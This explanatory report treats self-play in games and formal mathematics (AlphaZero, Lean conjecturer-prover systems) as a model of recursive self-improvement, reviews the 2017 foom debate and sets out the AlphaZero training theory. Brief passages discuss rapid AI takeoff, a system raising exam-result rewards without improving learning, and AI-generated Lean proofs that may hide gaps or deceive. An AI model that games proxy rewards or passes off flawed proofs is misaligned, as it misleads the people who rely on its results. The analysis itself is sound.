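# Game self-play and mathematical self-play as models of recursive self-improvement

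## Self-play, formal proof and recursive self-improvement: the ideas needed

In self-play, a computer program trains by playing against copies of itself or by setting itself problems. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that in 2017 went from random moves to superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, in each case within a day. More recently, researchers have built systems that invent mathematical statements, try to prove them and train on the proofs that succeed. Because there are always more theorems to prove, whereas improvement at chess ends at perfect play, the mathematical systems can look like a small working model of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains make it better at producing further gains.

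### Self-play and closed games

Tic-tac-toe is enough to show how self-play works. A program keeps a table with one number for each position that can arise on the board (there are fewer than 6,000). The number is an estimate of how the game will end for noughts, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. Every entry starts at one half. The program plays both sides, usually picking the move that leads to the highest number for noughts or the lowest for crosses, and occasionally picking a random one. After each game, it shifts the numbers for the positions that arose slightly towards the actual result.

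At first the moves make no sense, but some games end with three noughts in a row, so positions with two noughts and a gap begin to score well for noughts. The crosses side, which uses the same table, then begins to block. Once blocking is routine, the only way left to win is to make two threats at once. The table's scores come to reflect that tactic, and then the defence against it. Eventually every game is a draw, apart from those decided by an occasional random blunder, and the scores hardly change.

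The course notes *RL in action* set a standard exercise, which asks what would change if a tic-tac-toe learner trained against itself instead of against an opponent who moves at random. The learner can keep beating a random opponent with simple traps, but a copy of itself avoids those traps as soon as the learner knows about them. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) makes the same point in terms of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. The opponent is the learner's environment, and self-play replaces that environment with the learner's own algorithm. The practice therefore gets harder as fast as the learner improves, and nobody has to supply a stronger teacher.

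Tic-tac-toe, chess, shogi and Go are closed games, with fixed rules, legal moves and winning conditions. A program can thus generate as many games as its hardware allows and score them all without a human judge. These games are also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Two-player games of this kind have optimal play, which no opponent can do better against, and this sets a ceiling on skill. Bright children learn to play tic-tac-toe optimally. Nobody has computed optimal play for chess, though strong players have long believed that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

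Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and a neural network with random settings. The program played itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. It scored each finished game as +1, 0 or −1, and training adjusted the network to predict those scores and the moves that the search preferred. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program already far stronger than any human, after four hours of training. In shogi, it overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours. In Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, in 2016. The fully trained program played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. The training times understate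 the computation involved, because 5,000 special-purpose chips generated the practice games in parallel.

### Formal mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose for other mathematicians, who fill in the small steps and sometimes miss an error. Formal mathematics is mathematics in a language in which a computer checks every step. The most widely used such language in AI research is Lean. Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

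```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The text between the theorem's name and `:=` is the statement that for every natural number n there is a number k such that n + n = 2 × k. The second line is the proof. It uses n as k, then applies `omega`, a ready-made procedure for simple arithmetic, to prove the remaining equation, n + n = 2 × n. Lean would reject the proof if k were n + 1 instead.

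The program that accepts or rejects a proof is the proof checker, called the kernel in Lean. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, acceptance means that the kernel has checked a proof supplied by a person or another program, and has confirmed that it proves exactly the given statement from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The manual treats the meaning of the statement as a separate question, which no checker settles. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this can state a theorem about differences and prove it correctly, even though the theorem doesn't say what they meant.

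Acceptance also has nothing to do with whether a theorem is interesting. The editor gives 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever the same pair of blue check marks as it would give a deep theorem. This hardly matters when a person has picked the theorem, but it matters a great deal when a system picks its own.

A Lean author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, and a later theorem that relies on the unfinished one will still show its check marks. A separate command exposes the gap by listing the axioms behind a proof. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive code, and for high-stakes cases it recommends rebuilding the proof in isolation and comparing the result with a trusted copy of the statement. After that, readers still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel and the few tools around it. That is little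 to take on trust by the standards of any other field, which is why people compare a proof checker's verdict with the result of a chess game.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker only has to confirm that the rules of the logic permit each step. A prover has to come up with the steps, and at most points the rules permit endless continuations, nearly all of them useless. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, describes the design principle that exploits this difference: the procedures that search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that they produce a proof in a small core language that a simple program can verify.

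In the experiments Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP*, a language model at one point produced 2.5 million attempted proofs of statements it had not yet managed to prove, and 131 were correct, about one in 19,000. No human could have picked those out by hand, but the checker did so mechanically, so a model that almost always failed could still supply correct training examples. However, in early trials on their hardware, verifying Lean proofs took twice as long as generating them, until Dong and Ma began to penalise proofs that were slow to check.

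### The conjecturer and the prover

A chess program gets a well-matched opponent by copying itself. Proving a theorem involves no opponent, so mathematical self-play needs another source of practice at the right level. A model training on a fixed list of problems soon runs out of useful ones, because it has solved the easy ones, and nearly all its attempts at the hard ones fail and give it nothing to learn from.

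The usual remedy is to split the work between a conjecturer, which proposes new statements, and a prover, which tries to prove them. In STP a single language model plays both roles. As conjecturer it receives a known theorem with its proof and writes a related statement. As prover it makes several attempts at that statement, and a proof checker marks each one. Correct proofs become training data for the prover, except proofs of statements it finds easy. The conjecturer trains on its own statements that were hard but solvable, which Dong and Ma defined as having a solve rate (the share of attempts that end in an accepted proof) above zero and no higher than one quarter. As the prover improves, its solve rate on these statements rises above one quarter, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones.

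A conjecturer working with a prover differs from a chess program playing its copy, though both are called "self-play". Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, point out that most theory about self-play concerns adversaries, typically in zero-sum games, whereas the conjecturer and the prover have unequal roles and cooperate. A chess player does well to make the game as hard as possible for the opponent, but a conjecturer that did the same to the prover would produce statements nobody can prove. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a good problem and write that decision into the training.

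### Recursive self-improvement and three kinds of loop

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reproduces the core of it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could "design even better machines". Those machines could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion.

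Good's argument doesn't specify how much each machine improves on the last. Each machine could design a better one while the gains halve at every step, from one unit of ability to a half, then a quarter, and so on. Improvement would then never end, but the total gain would never reach two units. Good's premises are as consistent with this as with an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accordingly uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range of cases, including those in which the gains soon become negligible.

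Self-improvement is recursive when the system gets better at *improving*, and many processes loosely called self-improvement lack this property. It helps to distinguish three loops.

In a fixed-method loop, such as AlphaZero's, people write a learning procedure, and running it makes a model better at a task. A stronger AlphaZero generates better practice games, so its earlier gains did contribute to later ones. But the rule for producing practice games (play the current version of yourself from the starting position), the design of the network and the way each batch of games altered it all stayed the same throughout. Training made AlphaZero much better at chess without improving its ability to devise ways to learn chess.

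In a practice-choosing loop, the model also selects what to work on, and training changes how it selects. Conjecturer-prover systems work this way. Their designers still decide what makes a problem worth posing and how a proof updates the model, so the model controls only which problems it works on.

In a method-improving loop, the model alters the learning procedure itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the criterion of whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next change. One of its examples, Hyperagents, pairs an agent that does tasks with a second agent that rewrites the first and can itself be rewritten. The survey also notes that the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants, so skill at a task can differ from skill at improvement even within one system.

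*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots, makes the distinction measurable. Let J be a learner's score on some test. If training turns a learner L into L′ and J(L′) > J(L), the system acts better. To compare a new training procedure P′ with the old procedure P, one trains the same starting learner L₀ once with each, under the same budget. The new procedure teaches better if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). A rising curve of playing strength or of theorems proved is evidence only for the first inequality. Good's argument requires something like the second to hold repeatedly.

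### Three senses of "unbounded"

When people call mathematical self-play unbounded, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the supply of tasks is endless, so there is always something harder to learn. Mathematics passes this test and tic-tac-toe fails it, but the test is weak. Even multiplication passes, since there is always a longer pair of numbers to multiply.

They may mean sustained improvement, in which the system keeps getting better instead of reaching a plateau, where further training brings little or no gain. This is a claim about the learner rather than about the supply of problems, since a prover can stall with infinitely many theorems still unproved.

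Or they may mean accelerating improvement, in which each gain makes the next one come faster. A system that improved by the same amount every month forever would show sustained improvement without acceleration. Nor does a period of acceleration establish that improvement will last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that growth that speeds up for a while is often the lower half of an S-shaped curve, which later flattens out.

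### The argument in numbered premises

The reasoning that leads from board games to AI improving itself without limit runs as follows.

1. Self-play needs no human data. AlphaZero had the rules of each game and no human games to study.
2. In games, self-play passed human level, so human skill is not a limit on what it can reach.
3. Mathematics has the same kind of exact feedback as a game, through the proof checker, and it has no last problem.
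4. Self-play in mathematics can therefore grow without limit.
5. The gain carries over to AI research, so that a system which keeps getting better at mathematics also keeps getting better at building its successors.

Each of these can fail separately. Premise 1 is true of AlphaZero but does not automatically hold in mathematics. Dong and Ma began with a language model already trained on human text and proofs, and gave it tens of thousands of existing statements to work from. The step from 3 to 4 goes from an endless supply of tasks to sustained improvement, which is a different claim. Dong and Ma write that the field needs an algorithm that can "run and self-improve indefinitely without more data", and they present this as an aim.

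Premise 5 is the most demanding. It requires transfer, which is improvement on tasks outside the system's training, and specifically transfer to designing better learning methods. An explosion of the kind Good described would also require each round of improvement in those methods to come faster or bring larger gains than the one before. AlphaZero does not support this premise. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, so nothing the program learned at chess carried over even to shogi.

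## Arguments from analogy: what people inferred from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, two months before AlphaZero, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that played only Go. It started from random moves, studied no human games and was far stronger than any person after three days of self-play. People began arguing almost at once about what this meant for AI in general, and many of their arguments have since reappeared in debates about mathematics.

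### Yudkowsky's case for fast gains

The exchange revived an older debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. The debate was about whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson thought it unlikely. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected an AI's abilities to depend on knowledge built up field by field and on specialised components that many companies would make and sell to one another, so that no single project could get far ahead.

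Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero did not fit the view that the need for accumulated knowledge holds back rapid progress. Go players had spent centuries working out opening patterns and tactics and teaching them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge, and it was the strongest version of AlphaGo so far. If the view were right, discarding the knowledge should have made the program weaker.

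The design had become simpler too. The earlier AlphaGo had one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and it began by training on expert games. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and no hand-made features. No market of specialist suppliers had contributed parts to it. Yudkowsky agreed that other companies couldn't simply copy it, but attributed this to Google's special chips, DeepMind's in-house expertise, or both.

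Yudkowsky also argued from the speed of progress in Go. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that human opponents no longer mattered. His original case for foom had relied mostly on self-improvement, but here people had improved and simplified a design, and the programs' ability had still risen sharply. He concluded that a jump resembling foom doesn't require self-improvement.

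That conclusion matters for anyone who wants to use self-play as a model of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the intelligence explosion, offered AlphaGo Zero as an example of rapid gain *without* recursion. He repeated the point that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), writing that Go-playing ability had scaled up fast without anything he would remotely consider a "seed AI", his term for a system able to design better AIs. His argument doesn't depend on any of the three senses of "unbounded", because one large jump followed by a permanent plateau would support it equally well, provided that the jump went far enough.

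Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise perfectly by itself. He agreed that it is, but pointed out that human players had the same closed system and still needed centuries. He argued that anyone who keeps the objection must also assume that the world outside Go contains facts so hard to learn that even a system able to do centuries of human-style learning in three days could not learn them quickly. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if it were false, and he asked people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

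This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks Go was easy for machines only because its rules are fixed. It is weaker in fields where learning requires waiting for results, because thinking faster doesn't make a crop ripen or a clinical trial finish sooner.

Whether AlphaGo Zero learned efficiently depends on whether it is compared with all of humanity or with one player. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post roughly estimated that people have played five trillion games of Go, assuming 120 million players at two games a day for 60 years. AlphaGo Zero played about five million, so it seems a million times more efficient than humanity. On the same assumptions, though, one devoted player plays only 44,000 games in a lifetime, so AlphaGo Zero needed more than a hundred lifetimes of play. Another commenter doubted that counting games was informative, since serious players also learn a great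 deal from set problems and from going over games together.

### Hanson's reply: one more tool

Hanson replied that the dispute had always been about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. He argued that rapid progress at a single game was weak evidence on that question.

Hanson placed AlphaGo Zero in a long line of simple, general tools. Computers have sorted lists better than people for decades, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, makes better predictions than people do in many fields. None of these tools came close to producing broad human-level ability. In Hanson's experience of software, people solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and managing the resulting complexity becomes the main difficulty. He saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed, or nearly the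 last.

The best rejoinder came from commenters on that reply. Programs for chess and Go used to capture the structure of the game through an elaborate combination of hand-built parts, as Hanson's view predicts. AlphaGo Zero replaced much of that combination with one learning method and played better as a result. The method was a new tool that also made a number of existing ones unnecessary. If that keeps happening at higher and higher levels, the complexity that Hanson relied on could disappear. Commenters also cited image recognition and Atari games, where the same family of techniques had already replaced specialised methods, so Go was perhaps the third or fourth such case.

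Hanson replied that days without a breakthrough also count as evidence. A large terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each quiet day is slight evidence that they are becoming rarer, and occasional large attacks would be expected even at a constant rate. Similarly, the discovery of a powerful tool slightly favours Yudkowsky's view, while each day without one slightly favours Hanson's, so the evidence might cancel out over the whole period.

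Hanson's accounting is sound as far as how often powerful tools appear, but he didn't really answer the commenters' point about what this particular tool had done to the others.

In the same discussion, one of Yudkowsky's commenters wondered whether the method would work for chess. Another doubted it, arguing that counting pieces takes little computation and is a good guide to who is winning in chess, so a program that searches very fast should beat one that spends its time on a large neural network. Within weeks, AlphaZero beat Stockfish. The doubter conceded that the result was impressive, but estimated that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 times as much processing power, enough to strengthen Stockfish by a similar amount. The method therefore worked in a game where an informed observer expected it to fail, though hardware may explain some of the margin.

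### Christiano: a program chasing its own search

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, focused more on the mechanism. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first published the same month, is the clearest short explanation of why self-play produces gains.

As in AlphaZero, the network guides a search, and training then moves the network's first guess closer to the search's result. AlphaGo Zero's search takes 1,600 steps for each move.

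Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 40%, and the search raises it to 70%. Training then moves the network's probability towards 70%. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can explore further ahead and may raise the probability to 85%, which becomes the new training target. Christiano called the step that turns a weak guess into a stronger choice "capability amplification". If p is the network's guess and F(p) is the search's result, training repeatedly moves p towards F(p).

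Christiano described the natural end of this process as a fixed point. When p = F(p), searching no longer changes the program's choice of moves, so the network has nothing more to learn from it. The mechanism doesn't guarantee that improvement goes on forever, let alone that it speeds up, and how far it goes depends on F.

Christiano wanted to use the same scheme well beyond games. A question-answering system, for example, could break a hard question into parts, answer each part with a copy of itself, combine the answers and then learn to give the combined answer directly. His purpose was safety, and he hoped to find a form of amplification that made a well-behaved system smarter while keeping it well behaved. Alex Mennen (2018) pointed out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people usually measure a Go program on a single scale of success, so Go doesn't separate how capable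 a system is from whether it does what people want.

Go also provides a check that question-answering lacks, because somebody eventually wins however badly both sides play. A commenter noted that this keeps the program's predictions from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. A proof checker plays a similar role in mathematics, as long as someone has specified the statement to prove.

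### The case that Go is an easy problem

Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued that the game itself explained much of the success. In an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018), he listed the properties that make a learning task easy and observed that Go has all of them:

- It is deterministic and discrete: a move always has the same effect, and there are no positions in between.
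- It is static: the board doesn't change while the player thinks.
- It is fully observable and fully known: nothing is hidden, and the program has the complete rules.
- It is single-agent, in Kurenkov's classification, even though two people play it.
- It is episodic: each game ends and the next one starts afresh.
- It is cheap to simulate and easy to score.

The one difficulty in Go is the enormous number of possible moves. Kurenkov concluded that Go might be the hardest of the easy problems but was still easy. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued similarly in Scientific American that the approach would not work for language or robotics, which have no clear objective to optimise.

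Results in Dota 2, a team video game, soon weakened part of this argument. Kurenkov's earlier version of it, *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018), had described the game as far beyond the reach of the methods of the time. By the time of the essay in The Gradient, OpenAI's programs had trained by self-play and beaten a team of human players, even though Dota 2 lacks several properties on the list. Kurenkov acknowledged this but argued more narrowly that Dota is still a simulated game, so a program can play thousands of years of it.

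Proving a given statement in Lean has nearly every property on Kurenkov's list. Each step has a definite result, the prover can see the whole state of the proof, the rules stay the same, and a program checks the proof. His objection is therefore weak against extending self-play from Go to formal proof, but much stronger against extending it from there to AI research. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which can take weeks of expensive computation. Results vary from run to run, and a method that helps on one test may do harm on another.

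Kurenkov also made an argument that weakens Yudkowsky's first one. He thought that a program given human games, or experience of other board games, would probably reach the same superhuman level, although starting from nothing made for a dramatic demonstration. If so, AlphaGo Zero showed that human knowledge was unnecessary for Go, but not that discarding it made the program better. The simpler design and improved training could account for the gain by themselves.

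### Chollet against the intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, disputed Good's argument itself in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He held that intelligence is always part of a larger system, and that people who imagine an explosion picture a brain in a jar that keeps getting smarter regardless of its surroundings. He also argued that all known intelligence is specialised, with Go programs specialised for playing Go, octopuses for being octopuses and humans for being human. In support, he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem.

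In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky rebuts the argument from the theorem fairly easily. "Every possible problem" includes worlds without any pattern, where a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next toss. The actual world is full of patterns, so one method can be better than another across all the problems the world is likely to present. For example, humans can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, even though evolution prepared neither for it.

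Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to about the role of surroundings. Chollet pointed to children who grew up without human company and never developed normal human abilities. Yudkowsky replied that Go had once seemed to require learning from others too. No talented beginner could reinvent the game alone and beat a professional, yet AlphaGo Zero did the equivalent in three days. He also wrote that civilisation as a whole "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since there were no aliens to teach it.

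The remark is clever, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Civilisation developed without a teacher, but people could still test their ideas against the world, and they kept learning from failed harvests, collapsed bridges and surprising experiments. Self-play in a closed game comes much nearer to learning without a world to test ideas against.

Chollet's most relevant argument was about pace. He said science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to further discoveries. But he estimated that its progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists and the resources they use have grown enormously. In this report's terms, Chollet accepted sustained improvement but denied accelerating improvement, so a self-play system that never reached a plateau would not refute him.

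### From games to experience and mathematics

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and its successors, made the case for going beyond human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that a system trained to imitate people can't get beyond what people know, and that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out. They also argue that scoring by human judges limits a system, because it can't learn to prefer an idea that the judges undervalue.

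Silver and Sutton's remedy is for systems to learn from the consequences of their own actions. A system that keeps improving will soon outgrow practice material generated by a fixed procedure, so the material has to improve with the learner, as an opponent does in self-play. Their leading example is DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and produced another 100 million by interacting with a proof checker.

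That example supports them on scale, since there were a thousand machine-made proofs for every human one. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which needed only the rules of Go, AlphaProof still relied on human work, starting from proofs that mathematicians had taken years to write.

Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with "potentially unlimited scalability" as the size of the network, the amount of experience and the thinking time increase. This claim is about adding resources, and a system could satisfy it while needing ten times the hardware for each further gain of the same size. They also say that such systems never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards.

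To close the gap, Silver and Sutton propose using measurable signals from the world, such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels, and letting users' feedback adjust how a system combines them. This is the least secure part of the argument, because a game's result defines success, while an exam result only indicates learning, and a system can raise exam results without improving learning. They expect people to notice such failures and correct the reward step by step, but admit that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

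Their argument requires an endless supply of tasks and sustained improvement, but not acceleration. They are cautious about acceleration, suggesting that the real world may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement because physical experiments take time. That brake doesn't apply to mathematics, the most tempting domain for the analogy, because a prover can try its next idea as soon as the checker has finished with the last one.

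Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company based on these ideas (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*). In an interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he described its mission as "making first contact with superintelligence", meaning a system that discovers new forms of science, technology, government or economics for itself. By then the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

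Ineffable Intelligence's investors describe its goal in more detail. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* adds that, if the company succeeds, the system will go on discovering knowledge and skills endlessly. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* mentions theorems that nobody has yet proved. All three firms are describing an aim, and they make money if others come to believe in it. "Endlessly" implies sustained improvement, and "all knowledge" extends AlphaGo Zero's independence from human data to every field at once. AlphaProof, the closest thing to a precedent in mathematics, was not independent of human data.

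Sutton has a company too, Oak Lab. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed defend a "big world hypothesis", the view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a learner must keep updating what it knows. This implies an endless supply of tasks, but it also raises a problem for self-play. If every simulator is much smaller than the world, a system that practises only inside one may run out of useful lessons while there is still plenty to learn from the world.

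The most careful statement of the idea for mathematics is a talk by the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora. In the Princeton University abstract, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, he asks whether AI systems can surpass the experts who supplied their training data. He treats self-improvement as a hypothesis and names three ingredients: training data that models produce themselves, reinforcement learning, and reasoning that a formal checker verifies as it proceeds. His examples are the Lean prover Gödel Prover V2 and a procedure for competition problems that set a record on a test of written proofs, at a cost of $20 to $30 per problem.

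Arora uses these to show how a system can sometimes escape a "cognitive well", a state in which its reasoning has settled on something mediocre and small changes only make it worse. A self-improving system can plateau in such a well, so Arora's question is about sustained improvement, not acceleration. But escaping a well on one problem isn't yet self-improvement, because a better procedure for using a trained model doesn't change the model unless someone trains it on the results. In the abstract, Arora presents the work as evidence that self-improvement is feasible and says that important hurdles remain.

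Companies that build formal provers are less reserved. Axiom launched in 2025 with the stated aim of building a self-improving reasoner that would begin as an AI mathematician. A prover that only got better at proving theorems would need sustained improvement in mathematics, but a company that hopes to go from there to general reasoning also needs that improvement to transfer. The prospect of general reasoning makes such a firm worth a large investment, so the firm has good reason to talk about transfer before anyone has measured it.

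### What evidence would count

Before 2017, a reasonable person could believe that no program would surpass the best human players of a deep game without first learning from them. AlphaGo Zero was a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. One success is not enough to show that the method would work in another field, because that field would have to share whatever features made it work in Go, and a single case can't identify them. AlphaGo Zero had an exact score, abundant practice and a perfectly matched opponent all at once, and any of these might have been essential.

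Some people in the 2017 exchange said what evidence would shift their views. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson named two things that would support Yudkowsky's view: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence. In another post on the same dispute, he asked for a dataset of software projects to show whether some class of AI programs produces unusually large and general advances. Yudkowsky wrote that fast learning of the facts that supposedly take humans centuries to learn should worry his opponents, but he named no observation in his post that would count against his own view.

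Those tests are mostly about simplicity and breadth. Another commenter proposed a test for recursion, saying that if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own design and saw no large improvement, that would be evidence against foom.

Three years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that much of Yudkowsky's post also fitted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had a simple, standard design, outperformed many specialised systems without being adjusted for their tasks, and had improved on its predecessor largely by being bigger. This is close to the evidence Hanson had accepted as relevant, a record of systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. But AlphaGo Zero had combined its simple design with independence from human knowledge, while GPT-3, the first system to show the same simplicity across many fields, got its breadth from an enormous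 quantity of human writing.

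## Why self-play reaches optimal play in closed games: the theory

The mathematics of self-play narrows down which features of Go AlphaGo Zero's method needed, because each guarantee holds only under certain conditions. AlphaGo Zero's success alone could not identify those features.

### The AlphaZero loop, step by step

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess about what to play. It also returns a value between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player about to move.

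Before choosing each move in a training game, the program refines these guesses with a tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through positions that earlier simulations explored, until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program averages that value into its record for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

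To decide which move to follow at each point, the program computes a score for every legal move a and takes the highest. Silver and colleagues described this rule only in words. Grill and colleagues (2020) give the formula in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations after move a, p(a) is the network's probability for that move, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The search favors moves that have turned out well, and moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. Each new try shrinks the part of the score that comes from the network, so the search soon stops favoring a move with disappointing results.

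After the last simulation, the program counts how many went to each move and plays a move at random in proportion to the counts. The other side does the same, using the same network. When the game ends, the rules give a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the search's visit shares π for the move probabilities, and z for the value v. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

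l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the sum penalises differences between the network's probabilities and the search's, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. AlphaGo Zero had generated its practice games with the best version so far, and switched to a newer one only if it won more than 55% of the games in a test match. AlphaZero dropped that test and always used the latest network.

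An example with invented numbers shows how the search changes the network's guess. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose also that every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1 and every simulation through B returns 0.5, although real values would vary. Let c be 1, let Q be 0 for an untried move, and let the search run 20 simulations.

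At first all three scores are zero, so the search breaks the tie in favour of A, the move with the highest probability. A also gets the second simulation, with a score of 0.1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.40 against 0.30 for B. Before the third simulation, A's score has fallen to 0.38 and B's has risen to 0.42. The search tries B and gets a value of 0.5, which raises B's score to 0.76. Most of the remaining simulations go to B.

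| Move (invented numbers) | Network's probability | Value found | Simulations | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1 | 5 | 25% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 15 | 75% |
| C | 10% | none | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the network's value for this position was 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win. The value part of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The probability part is 1.03, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the target. Training adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, so the next search of a similar position starts from a better guess.

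### Why the loop improves play, and where it can fail

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing moves. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines an improvement step as a change to a policy that makes it do at least as well from every position and, unless it was already optimal, better from at least one.

A player with a fixed policy can take such a step against an opponent whose policy is also fixed. At each position, the player works out how every move would turn out if it then went back to its old policy, and chooses the best one. The new policy cannot do worse than the old one, because the change at any single position either helps or makes no difference, and changes later in the game can only add to the benefit. A finite game has only finitely many policies that pick one definite move per position, so a player who repeats the step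 must eventually reach a policy that is optimal against that opponent.

This guarantee requires the exact value of every move, but AlphaZero has only estimates. Its search improves the policy as long as the estimates are accurate enough for the current policy, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023). Accurate values take time to learn, because a game of 80 moves gives 80 sets of visit counts but only one result. The search partly compensates by averaging many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. Traditional chess programs instead assume the best reply at every turn, which, as Silver and colleagues point out, carries the largest error up to the move being considered.

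Too few simulations can make the step fail even if the values are right. In the invented example, the search never tried C, so C's target is 0% regardless of its value. If C were a winning sacrifice, training would make the network less likely to choose it. With the same numbers, the search would first try C on the 33rd simulation, so a search of 800 would not miss it. But a position in Go can have more than 300 legal moves, and a search of 800 could still miss some of them. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves.

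Grill and colleagues worked out what the visit counts amount to. They approximate the move probabilities y that maximise

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(p, y)

where KL measures how far y is from the network's guess p, and λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The search thus strikes a balance between the values it has found and the guess it started from, and the guess counts for less as simulations accumulate. In the invented example, the exact solution is about 24% for A, 72% for B and 3% for C, so C stays in play. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution, and it beat the original in their tests, especially when each search had few simulations.

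Another repair is Gumbel AlphaZero, which *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes as drawing a random set of candidate moves, eliminating the weaker ones in rounds and building its training target from estimated values instead of visit counts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its search provably improves on the network's guess, which is unusual among methods of this type. The original AlphaZero had no such guarantee, but it used enough simulations to closely approximate a procedure that does.

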